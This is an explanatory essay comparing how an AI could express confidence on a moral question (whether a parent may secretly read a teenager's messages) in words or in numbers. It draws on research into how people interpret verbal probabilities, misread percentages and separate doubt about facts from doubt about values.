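# Stating an AI's confidence on moral questions in words or in numbers

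## What is being compared, and what would count as misleading?

An AI system that answers a moral question can also state its confidence as a percentage, a range of percentages, a word such as "probably", a label such as "moderate confidence", or some mixture of these. Researchers have long compared such forms in medicine, intelligence analysis and climate science. Since 2022, computer scientists have also worked on getting large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to state their uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 publications and found that 61% of the methods had the model state its confidence numerically.

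The most direct test for moral questions would give people the same verdict from an AI and vary only whether its confidence is stated in words or in numbers. Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Most of the evidence concerns factual questions and may apply only partly to moral ones.

### One question, five answers

A parent might ask an AI whether it is wrong to secretly read a 15-year-old's private messages. In HuffPost UK's *Am I Wrong To Read My Daughter's WhatsApp Messages?*, the parent of a 13-year-old asks an advice column nearly the same question. People disagree about the answer. Abigail Marsh, Blase Ur and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 10 teenagers and 10 parents of teenagers for a paper published by USENIX, a computing association. The parents commonly felt that none of their children's possessions should be exempt from monitoring, while the teenagers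 felt strongly that text messages were private.

Suppose the AI concludes "wrong", but with real doubt. It could express this to the parent (the "asker" below) in any of five formats.

| Format | The AI's answer |
|---|---|
| Number | "70% likely wrong" |
| Range | "60 to 80% likely wrong" |
| Verbal probability | "Probably wrong" |
| Hedge with a confidence level | "I lean towards wrong, with moderate confidence" |
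| Mixed format | "Probably wrong (60 to 80% likely)" |

The number states a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Here the claim is that reading the messages is wrong, and the credence is 0.7. Philosophers who study moral doubt use the same scale. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) apply it to a person's credence in a moral theory, but they do not assume that anyone's credences are precise, and their argument does not depend on the exact values. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that people also use judgement alone to put numerical probabilities on outcomes that nobody can formally calculate. The AI's 70% would be a judgement of this kind, since there is no record of how often secret reading turned out to be wrong in past cases.

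A verbal probability is a word or phrase that expresses a degree of likelihood, such as "probably" or "unlikely". Institutions sometimes assign fixed meanings to these words, but their definitions differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as 66 to 100%. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt used to have language models grade their own answers to multiple-choice questions defines "Likely" as 0.6 to 0.7 and "Very good chance" as 0.7 to 0.8, so a credence of 0.7 falls on the border. The parent doesn't have either list. A mixed format puts the numbers next to the words. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested wording such as "very unlikely (05–20%)" in an experiment with 924 participants.

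A hedge such as "I think", "it seems" or "I lean towards" weakens a claim without saying how likely it is to be true. Ulmer and colleagues collect evidence that people also hedge out of politeness, and that they hedge more often when addressing someone of higher status or when the consequences are serious. A parent who reads "I lean towards wrong" could easily take it as tact rather than doubt.

A confidence level, by contrast, is a label, usually low, moderate or high, that rates how well the available support backs a judgement. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) distinguish direct uncertainty, about the claim itself, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. In their example of a criminal trial, the direct uncertainty is about whether the accused is guilty, and the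 indirect uncertainty is about how far to trust the forensic expert whose evidence points to guilt. A lawyer may bring out the indirect uncertainty in cross-examination by questioning the expert's competence or access to the right data.

On this scheme, "moderate confidence" resembles a remark about how far to trust the expert, while the other four answers resemble estimates of the probability of guilt. The fourth format therefore differs from the rest in content as well as wording, and an experiment comparing it with "70% likely wrong" would test the difference in message as much as the difference in form.

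### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

The parent's question mixes two kinds of doubt. One is factual: whether the child will find out, whether there is a danger that the messages would reveal, and how badly discovery would hurt. Evidence can support or undermine answers to these questions. For instance, Nautilus' *Parents Shouldn't Spy on Their Kids* reports that children are more likely to feel invaded when parents intrude on personal matters, such as by secretly reading their texts, and that snooping damages the relationship.

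The rest is moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what is right or wrong rather than about the facts of the case. MacAskill and colleagues isolate it with an example in which the relevant facts are known. Alice has £20, which would buy either a pleasant restaurant meal or four bed nets that protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows everything relevant about what the money would do, but she doesn't know whether she has to give it away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. The parent could likewise be sure of every fact about the child and still be unsure whether a 15-year-old's privacy outweighs safety. Other people's interests complicate the weighing further. Common Sense Media's *Should You Read Your Kid's Texts?* warns that a search of a child's phone will inevitably turn up something about the child's friends.

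A single percentage can hide which sort of doubt lies behind it, and some invented numbers show how. Say that reading the messages is wrong if privacy outweighs safety, and wrong in any case if there is no danger for the messages to reveal. Let *v* be the AI's credence that privacy outweighs safety and *d* its credence that there is no such danger, and treat the two as independent. Then

credence that the act is wrong = *v* + (1 − *v*) × *d*

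The result is 0.7 when *v* = 0.7 and *d* = 0, so that all the doubt is about values, when *v* = 0 and *d* = 0.7, so that all the doubt is about facts, and for mixtures such as *v* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.4. Neither the number nor the phrase "probably wrong" shows which kind of doubt is involved, though the practical advice differs a good deal. If the doubt is factual, the parent can reduce it by talking to the child or a teacher before touching the phone. If it is about values, more information about this child will not help much.

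Ordinary people distinguish doubt about facts from doubt about values, though not completely, according to two studies in Theisen's *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (2024). In one, 265 people each described a moral question they were unsure about and rated statements about their doubt. Their ratings fell into three clusters: missing information, unclear consequences, and uncertainty about values. In the other, 402 people each judged eight prepared scenarios. Making the consequences uncertain mainly raised scores for the first two kinds of doubt, while adding a clash of values mainly raised scores for uncertainty about values. Each change also moved the other scores somewhat. The participants were rating their own doubt, and whether they would notice the difference in a chatbot's answer is untested.

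An AI's confidence that an act is wrong is also different from how wrong the act is. In *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*, Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril give the example of someone who is equally sure that it is wrong to lie to a friend for personal gain and wrong to kill an innocent person, yet regards the killing as far worse. An AI might be 95% confident that secret reading is a minor wrong, or 60% confident that it is a grave one. The parent who has to decide tonight needs to know both how confident the AI is and how serious the wrong would be, but none of the five answers includes the seriousness.

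Weather forecasters can check a prediction of rain against the next day's weather, but no later event shows whether the parent did wrong. Many people also doubt that there is a moral fact for the AI to be right about.

Theisen also has evidence for that doubt. In two further studies, with 365 participants in all, most people did not take moral uncertainty to concern an objective moral fact. In the second study, participants chose a relativist reading in more than two thirds of cases, taking moral uncertainty to be about one's own values or what one's culture accepts. Theisen therefore advises researchers to avoid terms that presuppose moral facts, and counts percentages among the wording that could mislead participants. The warning about percentages is an inference from how people understand moral uncertainty, as the studies did not test whether participants misread them.

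Some philosophers go further and deny that moral judgements are beliefs at all. They think the judgement that snooping is wrong expresses something closer to a desire or an intention. One such proposal treats moral uncertainty as ambivalence, or being pulled in two directions. "I lean towards wrong" would describe that state more naturally than "70% likely wrong".

Cohen and colleagues tested whether people's moral confidence at least has the structure of probability. If exactly one of two options must be right, a person's credences in them should add up to 1, but the strengths of their desires need not. The researchers gave 355 people dilemmas such as whether a country should admit refugees or send them back. Each person saw only one of the two options and responded by moving a marker along an unnumbered line. The researchers converted the marker's position to a score from 0 to 100, added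 the average scores for the two options and measured how far the sum was from 100. The gap averaged about 7 points for beliefs, 11 for moral judgements and 17 for desires. Moral judgements had a statistically significant difference from desires but not from beliefs.

This gives some justification for speaking of a credence that an act is wrong. The justification is limited because participants were asked to what extent they considered an option appropriate, and a person might answer by marking how good the option is rather than how sure they are.

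### Four tests

A format can mislead the parent even when the AI's verdict is sound, and a bad verdict can arrive in a format that conveys its confidence perfectly. To compare formats, then, one has to hold fixed what the AI has to convey and look at what the asker makes of it. The rules that developers set for their models, and the question whether a model's stated confidence matches its behaviour, concern the AI and not the form of words. A format misleads if, because of it, the asker does any of the following:

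1. misjudges how confident the AI is;
2. mistakes what the confidence is about or what it rests on;
3. shifts their own view further than the answer warrants;
4. loses information that they needed.

Misjudged confidence is the easiest to measure. A researcher asks the parent what probability the AI had in mind and compares the reply with the intended 0.7. A bare percentage has an almost built-in advantage here, because the parent can repeat it. That is a good reason not to rely on this test alone, though most studies of words and numbers centre on something like it.

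A reader can understand the number correctly and still mistake what it refers to or what it is based on. A parent may know that the AI said 70% and still take the figure for the share of people who disapprove, or for the output of some calculation. Van der Bles and colleagues describe a well-documented parallel in cancer classification. The International Agency for Research on Cancer sorts substances into classes such as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It gives "probably" no numerical meaning, and the classes don't indicate the size of the effect. Processed meat and cigarettes share the top class because the evidence of a link is equally convincing for both, although they are not equally carcinogenic, and this has confused the public ever since. A parent who hears "70% likely wrong" as "fairly seriously wrong" would likewise be mistaking strength of support for size of harm.

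The test of undue shift requires a standard for how much the AI's answer should move a parent's opinion. There is no agreed standard for moral advice, because the right amount depends on how far the parent ought to trust the AI. Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by taking two groups of parents with the same initial spread of opinion and having the AI convey the same confidence to each in a different format. The warranted shift is then the same for both groups, so if a percentage moves one group further than "probably" moves the other, at least one group has moved by the wrong amount. The comparison does not show which one, and it works less cleanly for a confidence level, because its content differs from that of a percentage or "probably".

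The most serious example of lost information that van der Bles and colleagues give is the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. It left out, or did not make clear enough, uncertainty expressed in the non-public intelligence assessments, and the later official inquiry called this a serious weakness. A number can also lose information. They quote Barack Obama's account of the meeting on whether Osama bin Laden was in a particular compound. Some intelligence officers put the chance at 30 or 40%, others at 80 or 90%, and Obama told the room that it was basically 50–50. Anyone who heard only the last figure would have missed the split. An AI's figure of 70% hides a similar split when it comes from one moral outlook that condemns the snooping outright and another that permits it, and the disagreement may be more useful to the parent than the figure.

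## How do people understand "probably wrong" and "possibly wrong"?

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. It called an attack "a serious possibility". According to Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff later asked what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the estimate, answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman and his colleagues had understood much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind. They had all agreed to the wording, but one had been thinking of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest of something in between.

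Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first assigned separate odds to eleven phrases, but dropped the idea because the distinctions were finer than intelligence data could justify. Their next scheme had five bands. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12, and the other bands covered even chances, "probably not" and "almost certainly not". They gave "possible" no number because Kent wanted analysts to save it for important matters that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they could not estimate. Under this scheme, "probably wrong" would express a credence between 0.63 and 0.87, and "possibly wrong" would mean that the AI could not estimate the odds.

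So many colleagues ignored or opposed the scheme that Kent stopped pressing for an agreed vocabulary. Other institutions later adopted official scales. In their research review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (2022), Dhami and Mandel report that readers still tend to interpret the terms in their own way.

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's paper published alongside Kent's essay, reports a survey in which 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers matched expressions to percentages. The analysts' most common answer for "probably" was 75%, and 90% of them answered within 10 points of that. Their most common answer for "possibly" was 50%, but only 53% answered within 10 points of it, and most answers were spread between 10% and 80%. Agreement on "believe" was about as poor as on "possibly". At least a fifth of respondents declined to give a percentage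 for "seems" or "feel". So "probably wrong" would have been fairly clear to these professionals, but "possibly wrong" and "it seems wrong" would not.

### How researchers measure a word

The simplest method is to ask people which number best fits a word. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople interpret such words in health information and how much they like them. The pooled average was 70% for "probable", 72% for "likely" and 43% for "possible". But individual answers ranged from 20 to 100% for "probable", from 0 to 80% for "rare" and from 10 to 100% for "common", so a doctor can't assume that every patient will think a "common" side effect is more likely than a "rare" one.

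When a person gives a single best number for a word, the number doesn't show how vague the word is to them. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, tested membership functions, which are curves that show how well each probability fits a word. The function μ<sub>w</sub>(*p*) is 0 if the probability *p* does not fit the word *w* at all, 1 if it definitely fits, and between 0 and 1 if it fits to some degree.

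To draw a parent's curve for "probably wrong", a researcher could ask the parent how well each of ten percentages, from 10 to 100%, matches what the AI might have meant. The best-rated percentage is the peak of the curve, and the distance between the lowest and highest percentages that fit the phrase is its spread. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) measured 18 expressions in three ways, including single numbers and ranges, and the results agreed closely. The study also found that phrases built on "probable" had the same numerical meaning as those built on "likely", so evidence about "likely" is relevant to "probably wrong" too.

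Even one person can use the same word for a very wide range of probabilities. Dhami and Mandel report that "possible" covered 63 percentage points for some physicians. The spread for "reasonable doubt", on which criminal verdicts depend, averaged around 40 points. People also seem to be poor at judging whether they have been understood. In research that Dhami and Mandel cite, these judgements were unrelated to whether people had communicated successfully. The parent could ask the AI what it meant by "probably", as the chairman asked Kent, but may see no reason to.

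The average probability people assign to "possible" looks stable from one collection of studies to the next: 43% in the health review, 42% in the research that Ulmer and colleagues cite, and 46% in a table of pooled human answers in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026). But few people may hold the average view. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic note that human readers split between values near zero and values near 50%. They also found that 19 language models put the word higher than people do.

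Kent's essay suggests a reason. Some people use "possible" for anything that is not ruled out, and others use it for a low chance, below 40, 30 or 20%. Someone who means "not ruled out" has no particular number in mind and may choose the middle of the scale. Wark's survey recorded a range as its midpoint, so it would have counted Kent's own range for "possible", 10 to 90%, as 50%.

Nearly all of these readings concern events or facts that someone could check in principle. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) comes a little closer to the moral case because its 94 participants assigned numbers to 14 expressions attached to statements they could not verify. As a group, they still ranked the expressions in the usual order. This gives some reason to expect that most parents would hear "probably wrong" as stronger than "possibly wrong".

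A moral verdict may also be open to a misreading that a forecast is not. An act can be wrong in some circumstances and acceptable in others, so a parent might take "possibly wrong" to mean "wrong in some families" rather than "the AI is unsure whether this is wrong". This is a guess about how parents would read the phrase.

### What the words convey besides likelihood

A word's numerical meaning depends partly on what it describes. People read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common, according to research that Ulmer and colleagues cite. Dhami and Mandel describe a similar effect in intelligence analysis, where people assigned higher numbers to low-probability words when the words described the chance of failure rather than success.

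If the effect carries over, a parent who thinks most secret reading is harmless will take "probably wrong" as a weaker verdict than a parent who thinks most of it is a betrayal. Each would then mistake some of their own opinion for the AI's. The effect might be modest. Petridis and colleagues mention an earlier study in which believing a statement raised the number assigned to the probability word in it, but much less for people than for language models.

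Words can also draw attention to either an event happening or it not happening, which psychologists call directionality. In an experiment from *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 481 UK residents chose a reason to complete a sentence about a flood. When the sentence called the flood "unlikely", 97% chose a reason why it would not happen. When the sentence gave it "a small possibility", only 20% did. The probabilities people had in mind don't explain the difference, since they averaged 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility".

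Kent had noticed the same difficulty, and warned in a footnote that calling something "improbable" when it had a 30% chance would probably sound more negative than the analyst intended. The choice of phrase can also affect decisions. Dhami and Mandel report that people were more likely to recommend a medical treatment when a positive phrase described its chance of working than when a negative one did, even though they took the positive phrase to mean a lower probability.

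Suppose the AI's credence that reading the messages is wrong is only 0.3. It could say "there is some chance that it's wrong" or "it's unlikely to be wrong", and both phrases would fit that credence. By analogy with the flood, "some chance" would bring to mind reasons to leave the phone alone, while "unlikely" would bring to mind reasons why looking is acceptable. The choice of phrase would therefore nudge the parent away from reading the messages or toward it.

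The wording may also affect what the parent thinks the answer is based on. In the same experiment, 48% of participants thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, while 22% thought so when the scientist called it "a small possibility". A parent could take "unlikely to be wrong" to mean that the AI is disagreeing with someone. "Possibly wrong" and "probably wrong" both draw attention to the chance that the answer is wrong, so choosing between them does not raise this problem.

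### Doubt or tact?

Listeners sometimes take a word like "possibly" to mean a higher probability when it describes a worse outcome. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert had 810 people in France imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" go deaf soon and would "possibly" suffer from insomnia. The two conditions were about equally common in France, and the researchers kept only participants who did not rate insomnia as the worse news. The probability that best fit "possibly" (the peak of its membership function) averaged 0.67 for deafness and 0.59 for insomnia.

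An older explanation was that worry draws people's attention to higher probabilities. Bonnefon and Villejoubert suspected instead that people think a doctor who says "possibly" knows, or nearly knows, the bad news and is breaking it gently. When asked whether the doctor was being tactful, 60% of participants said yes for deafness, but only 17% did for insomnia. The probabilities participants gave closely matched this judgement.

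| How participants understood the doctor | Average peak, "possibly" deaf | Average peak, "possibly" insomnia |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor was unsure | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The doctor was being tactful | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure in both cases gave nearly the same number for both conditions. Worry does not easily explain this, since deafness should have worried them too. The evidence is weaker than it would be if the study had manipulated tact directly, because participants chose between tact and doubt after giving their ratings, and some may have chosen tact to make sense of a high number.

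People do not always give higher numbers to more serious outcomes. In the health review by Andreadis and colleagues, a "rare" severe event averaged 10% and a "rare" mild one 14%, and "common" showed a similar gap. One possible reason is that "rare" and "common" describe how often something happens in a population, which leaves less room for tact than a doctor's remark to a patient. Dhami and Mandel add that the tendency to give worse outcomes higher numbers can reverse in a real exchange, because speakers choose softer words for worse news and listeners can then underestimate how likely it is.

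For the parent, the grave outcome would be a serious wrong. If the effect carries over to moral verdicts, a parent who sees secret reading as a deep betrayal will read more confidence into "possibly wrong" than a parent who sees it as slightly rude. Each parent's view of how bad the act is would affect their estimate of how confident the AI is.

Tact matters even when no disaster is expected, because people dislike being told they are wrong. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a count of probability terms used by speakers of American English, in which 39% softened a message rather than expressing likelihood. Their earlier experiment, reported in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face* (2005), comes closer to a moral verdict than anything else in this literature. They gave 112 students in Leeds statements from imaginary speakers. Some were neutral, such as a forecast of a snowstorm in Scotland,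 and others were criticisms or impositions, such as "you have made a big mistake" or "you will have to drive me to the airport". Each student saw all the statements with either "possibly" or "probably" added.

| Word | Median peak, neutral statements | Median peak, criticisms and impositions |
|---|---|---|
| "Possibly" | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| "Probably" | 0.66 | 0.85 |

"Possibly" in a criticism or an imposition conveyed a higher probability than "probably" in a neutral statement. Bonnefon and Villejoubert point out that all the criticisms and impositions addressed the listener as "you" or "your" and none of the neutral statements did, so the form of address may explain some of the difference.

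"Reading her messages is probably wrong" criticizes what the parent wants to do, and the criticism is harsher if the parent has already done it. If parents interpret it as the students interpreted "you have probably made a big mistake", they will think an AI that means 0.7 means about 0.85. If an AI says "possibly wrong" because it is unsure, parents may think it is politely telling them that the act is wrong.

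This inference depends on whether people expect tact from a machine. The speakers in the experiment had human first names. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* describes other studies in which listeners adjusted the number when they assumed the speaker was polite or cautious. A parent might make a large adjustment if they find chatbots unfailingly courteous, but none if they think of a chatbot as a calculator.

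### One answer, two parents

The Leeds results also suggest how far apart two readings of the same answer can be. In criticisms and impositions, the students' peaks for "probably" had a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the mean) of 0.19. Suppose parents' readings of "probably wrong" vary in the same way, and the AI's credence is 0.7.

A parent one standard deviation below the mean would understand 0.61, and a parent one standard deviation above it would understand 0.99. Say that both would leave the phone alone only if they thought that reading the messages was at least 75% likely to be wrong. The parent who understood 0.61 reads the messages and the parent who understood 0.99 does not, although the AI told them the same thing. For two parents chosen at random, the typical gap is √2 × 0.19, or about 0.27. (This is the root mean square, which gives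 large gaps extra weight.)

The same figures show how much of the misunderstanding comes from politeness and how much from plain disagreement about the word. The average squared error has two parts:

(mean reading − intended credence)² + (standard deviation)² = (0.80 − 0.70)² + 0.19² ≈ 0.010 + 0.036

The square root of the total is about 0.21, so a typical parent would be off by about 21 points. Disagreement among readers contributes more than three times as much to the total as the upward shift. A designer who knew about the shift could correct it by having the AI use a slightly weaker phrase, but no choice of phrase corrects for parents who understand it differently from one another. In neutral statements, the mean reading of "probably" was 0.67, close to the intended 0.7, but the typical error is slightly larger, at 0.23, because the readings varied more.

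"Possibly wrong" does much worse. If the AI uses it for a credence of 0.3, and parents read it as the students read "possibly" in criticisms and impositions (mean 0.70, standard deviation 0.25), the typical error is about 0.47. That estimate is probably too high, because the students gave "possibly" high readings even in neutral statements (mean 0.58), while the studies in the health review averaged 0.43. Even a mean reading of 0.43 would overstate the AI's credence.

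### The case for words

On this evidence, words convey the AI's confidence poorly. Their most obvious advantage is that people find them easier and more natural to use than numbers. Dhami and Mandel favour precise numbers for consequential decisions, but accept that words may be ideal in most everyday situations because they let a conversation flow. But a parent who asks a chatbot a question late at night may be having an everyday conversation and making a consequential decision at the same time.

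Words also let speakers be as vague as their knowledge is. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people can rarely compute precise probabilities and that verbal expressions help them approximate their confidence. Kent describes a related argument from his opponents at the intelligence agencies, whom he called the "poets". They held that a writer without the evidence to support "probably" could still use "may well" to suggest some likelihood, which Kent thought was fudging.

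He conceded that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and that those readers would miss the precision of a carefully calibrated "probable". The objection applies to the parent too. Someone who wants to know roughly what the AI thinks may learn that from "probably wrong" and have no use for the difference between 0.65 and 0.75.

A word can also convey how much evidence is behind a judgement. Herbstritt and Franke (2018), in *Complex probability expressions & higher-order uncertainty*, give the example of an urn with 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone who draws 8 balls and sees 5 red ones can say that the next ball "might" be red, but "will probably be red" sounds too strong. After 80 draws with 50 red balls, "probably" sounds right, even though the proportion of red balls drawn is still 62.5%.

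That example rests on intuitions about English, and it involves counting balls, which has no exact counterpart in moral questions. The nearest equivalent might be how many considerations the AI has weighed, or how well its view has stood up to objections. If parents pick up on such differences, they would take "might be wrong" to mean that the AI's view is tentative as well as uncertain. But a parent can't tell whether a particular "might" reflects thin support, a low credence or politeness.

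Directionality can also be useful. Someone who has to decide what to do needs reasons, and "there's a real chance that this is wrong" directs the parent to the reasons for holding back. Dhami and Mandel report that people find that verbal probabilities convey implicit recommendations more clearly than numerical ones. They also warn that such words can leave people "potentially manipulated and misled". Whether the nudge helps depends on whether the AI has good grounds for recommending anything, and a parent can't judge that from the wording alone.

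Early research found that most people prefer to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. Dhami and Mandel call this the preference paradox, and later studies have qualified both preferences. Physicians' preference for words weakened when they had to describe a drug's more severe side effects. Speakers also lean towards words when the uncertainty comes from their own lack of knowledge, and towards numbers when it comes from variation in outcomes. Doubt about whether privacy outweighs safety is not about varying outcomes, so on this pattern a human adviser would probably express it in words.

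Most receivers preferred numbers, alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues examined. The preference for numbers alone was often weaker. Among 210 cancer outpatients, 38% wanted both, 28% wanted just words and 16% wanted just numbers. In one of the two exceptions, mothers answered questions about the care of newborn babies, and 53% preferred words while 37% preferred numbers.

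These people were choosing how to hear about health risks, for which there are often records of how many patients were affected. A parent who likes to see "2% of patients" on a medicine leaflet may feel differently about "70% likely wrong", which isn't based on a count of anything.

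## What do people take "70% likely wrong" to mean?

A psychiatrist used to tell depressed patients that Prozac gave them a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem, such as impotence or loss of interest, and many of them became anxious. The psychiatrist then began saying instead that three to five out of every ten patients on the drug had such problems, and people seemed more at ease. The psychiatrist later asked patients how they had understood the original figure. Many had thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

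*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) uses this story to show that a number can be exact and still ambiguous. The patients had the right percentage but the wrong reference class, which is the set of people, events or occasions that a percentage refers to. Like "70% likely wrong", "You have a 30% chance" doesn't name a reference class, so listeners fill one in, and the misunderstanding can easily go unnoticed.

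### A 30% chance of rain

Rain forecasts provide the best evidence on this. In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what "There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Participants picked the best and worst of three interpretations: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last, that at least a trace of rain falls on 3 out of 10 days that follow conditions like today's.

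About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning. Only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did, and the most common choice there was that it would rain 30% of the time. In every European city, people also most often picked the meteorologists' meaning as the worst interpretation. One person in Milan called that meaning, a percentage of days, "most absurd". When people explained the forecast in their own words, several in New York and Berlin thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. Some in Amsterdam thought the figure indicated how much rain would fall.

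People who had spent a larger share of their lives with such forecasts were only slightly more likely to choose the correct answer (a correlation of 0.2). Official explanations may not have helped, because the Dutch weather institute's website described a 30 to 70% chance both as "possible" and as "in some places".

Later research found similar mistakes. University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) quotes the psychologist Susan Joslyn, who found that many people took a 20% chance of rain to mean rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) reviews surveys in which between half and 80% of people misinterpreted such forecasts. In one American survey of 1,337 people, about 3 in 10 thought the figure meant a share of the time and 2 in 10 a share of the region.

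According to the same paper, some of these errors come from the wording of the questions. "30% of the days like tomorrow" is awkward and hard to picture, and people tend to distrust statements that are hard to process. When the researchers described the correct answer as the share of tomorrow's forecasts that include rain, more participants chose it. In an earlier study that the paper discusses, 29% of people picked the correct answer in one multiple-choice question and 19% in another with slightly different wording, but only 7% picked it both times. This suggests that many people have no settled interpretation. Many of the people Gigerenzer and colleagues surveyed said they felt they knew what a chance of rain was but couldn't explain it.

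People who make either of the common mistakes think it will certainly rain and are unsure only where or when. A farmer who reads a 20% chance this way may postpone the harvest and lose part of the crop, but in practice the effect may be small. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain had to be before people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among those who understood the forecast, 54% among those who thought it was about time and 51% among those who thought it was about the region.

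It is hard to say whether people would misread moral percentages more often than weather forecasts. They have had much less practice with moral percentages, which have no published definition like the ones weather services give for their forecasts. But the word "likely" in "70% likely wrong" at least suggests uncertainty. Even so, chatbot users disagree about what "85% confident" means.

### Seven tenths of what?

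The parent could interpret the 70% in at least six ways.

| What the 70% might measure | What the parent might conclude |
|---|---|
| The AI's credence that the act is wrong | The AI leans against it but could be mistaken |
| The share of people who condemn the act | Most people would disapprove |
| The share of ethical theories that condemn it | Most systems of ethics rule it out |
| The share of similar cases in which it is wrong | It's wrong in most families, but perhaps not in this one |
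| How gravely wrong the act is | It's definitely wrong, and fairly serious |
| How far a borderline act counts as "wrong" | It's more wrong than not, and there is nothing further to find out |

The AI in the example uses "70%" to state its credence. A parent who understands this knows that the AI gives a 30% chance that its verdict is mistaken, and has a reason to ask what it is unsure about.

A parent who takes "70% likely wrong" to mean that 70% of people think the act is wrong makes the same mistake as those who took a 30% chance of rain to mean that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. An AI can be 70% sure that an act is wrong when hardly anyone condemns it. An opinion poll would be useful to someone worried about what relatives will say, but the majority can be wrong, and the result depends on who answers. Polls of parents and teenagers would probably give very different figures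 for secretly reading a teenager's messages.

The share of ethical theories is closer to what the AI means, because one way to reach a credence about an act is to start from credences in theories. If exactly one of the theories is true, and each either condemns the act or permits it, then

credence that the act is wrong = sum of the credences in the theories that condemn it

Suppose secret reading is wrong according to seven out of ten moral theories. If the AI finds all ten equally plausible, its credence that secret reading is wrong is 0.7. But if it gives half of its credence to one of the permissive theories and divides the rest equally among the other nine, that figure is 7 × 0.5/9, or about 0.39. The act would then be wrong according to 70% of the theories, even though the AI thinks it is probably acceptable. Counting theories is also somewhat arbitrary, since utilitarianism could count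 as one theory or as a dozen variants.

Reading "70% likely wrong" as a share of similar cases is like reading a weather forecast as a share of "days like tomorrow". A parent who hears "wrong in 7 out of 10 families like yours" would sensibly ask what sets the other three families apart. Perhaps a stranger has been contacting the child, or the child agreed to spot checks when the phone was bought. Asking this helps if the AI is unsure about the facts. But if the AI is unsure whether privacy outweighs safety, that doubt is the same for every family, and a parent who decides that theirs is one of the three exceptions has misunderstood the answer.

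In the gravity reading, 70 is a score out of 100 for how bad the act is, much as some people in Amsterdam treated 30% as an amount of rain. This reading also removes the doubt, because an act with a badness score of 70 is certainly wrong. The error would be worse with a low number. If the AI says "20% likely wrong", it thinks the act is probably fine, but this parent would hear that the act is a minor wrong.

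On the last reading, the act is a borderline case of "wrong", much as a man with thinning hair may be a borderline case of "bald". Glancing at a message that lights up on a locked phone, for example, may be a borderline case of a wrongful intrusion. *Normative certitude for expressivists* (Ridge, 2018) quotes the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, who argues that hesitating over a borderline case is not the same as being uncertain. In Schiffer's example, Sally is ambivalent about whether to call Tom bald but doesn't think she is ignorant of the real state of affairs. Ridge adds that people agonize over whether to reveal a friend's infidelity to the friend's spouse, but not over whether to call someone bald. A parent who thinks the act is merely borderline could reasonably stop looking for an answer, even though the AI's uncertainty is a reason to keep looking.

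Gigerenzer and colleagues thought forecasters could easily prevent misunderstandings by naming the reference class. They suggested adding that the percentage does not refer to how long, where or how much it will rain. An AI could similarly say, "I'm about 70% sure this is wrong. That's my own estimate, not the share of people who would condemn it or a measure of how bad it would be."

This might help less than they hoped. According to *Not as gloomy as we thought*, different formats and explanations have improved people's understanding of rain forecasts only slightly, if at all. Their suggested forecast also tells people that it rains 3 out of 10 times when meteorologists make this prediction. An AI has no record of how often its moral verdicts are right, so it can rule out the wrong readings but can't offer a similar count. Whether such an estimate justifies an exact number is a separate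 problem.

### How sure, how serious and how stable

People could easily confuse the AI's confidence that an act is wrong with how wrong the act is, because moral judgements vary in several ways at once. The philosopher Michael Smith distinguished three of these ways in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002). Certitude is how confident someone is in a moral judgement. Importance is how good or bad they judge the thing to be. Robustness is how stable their confidence is as they reflect and learn more.

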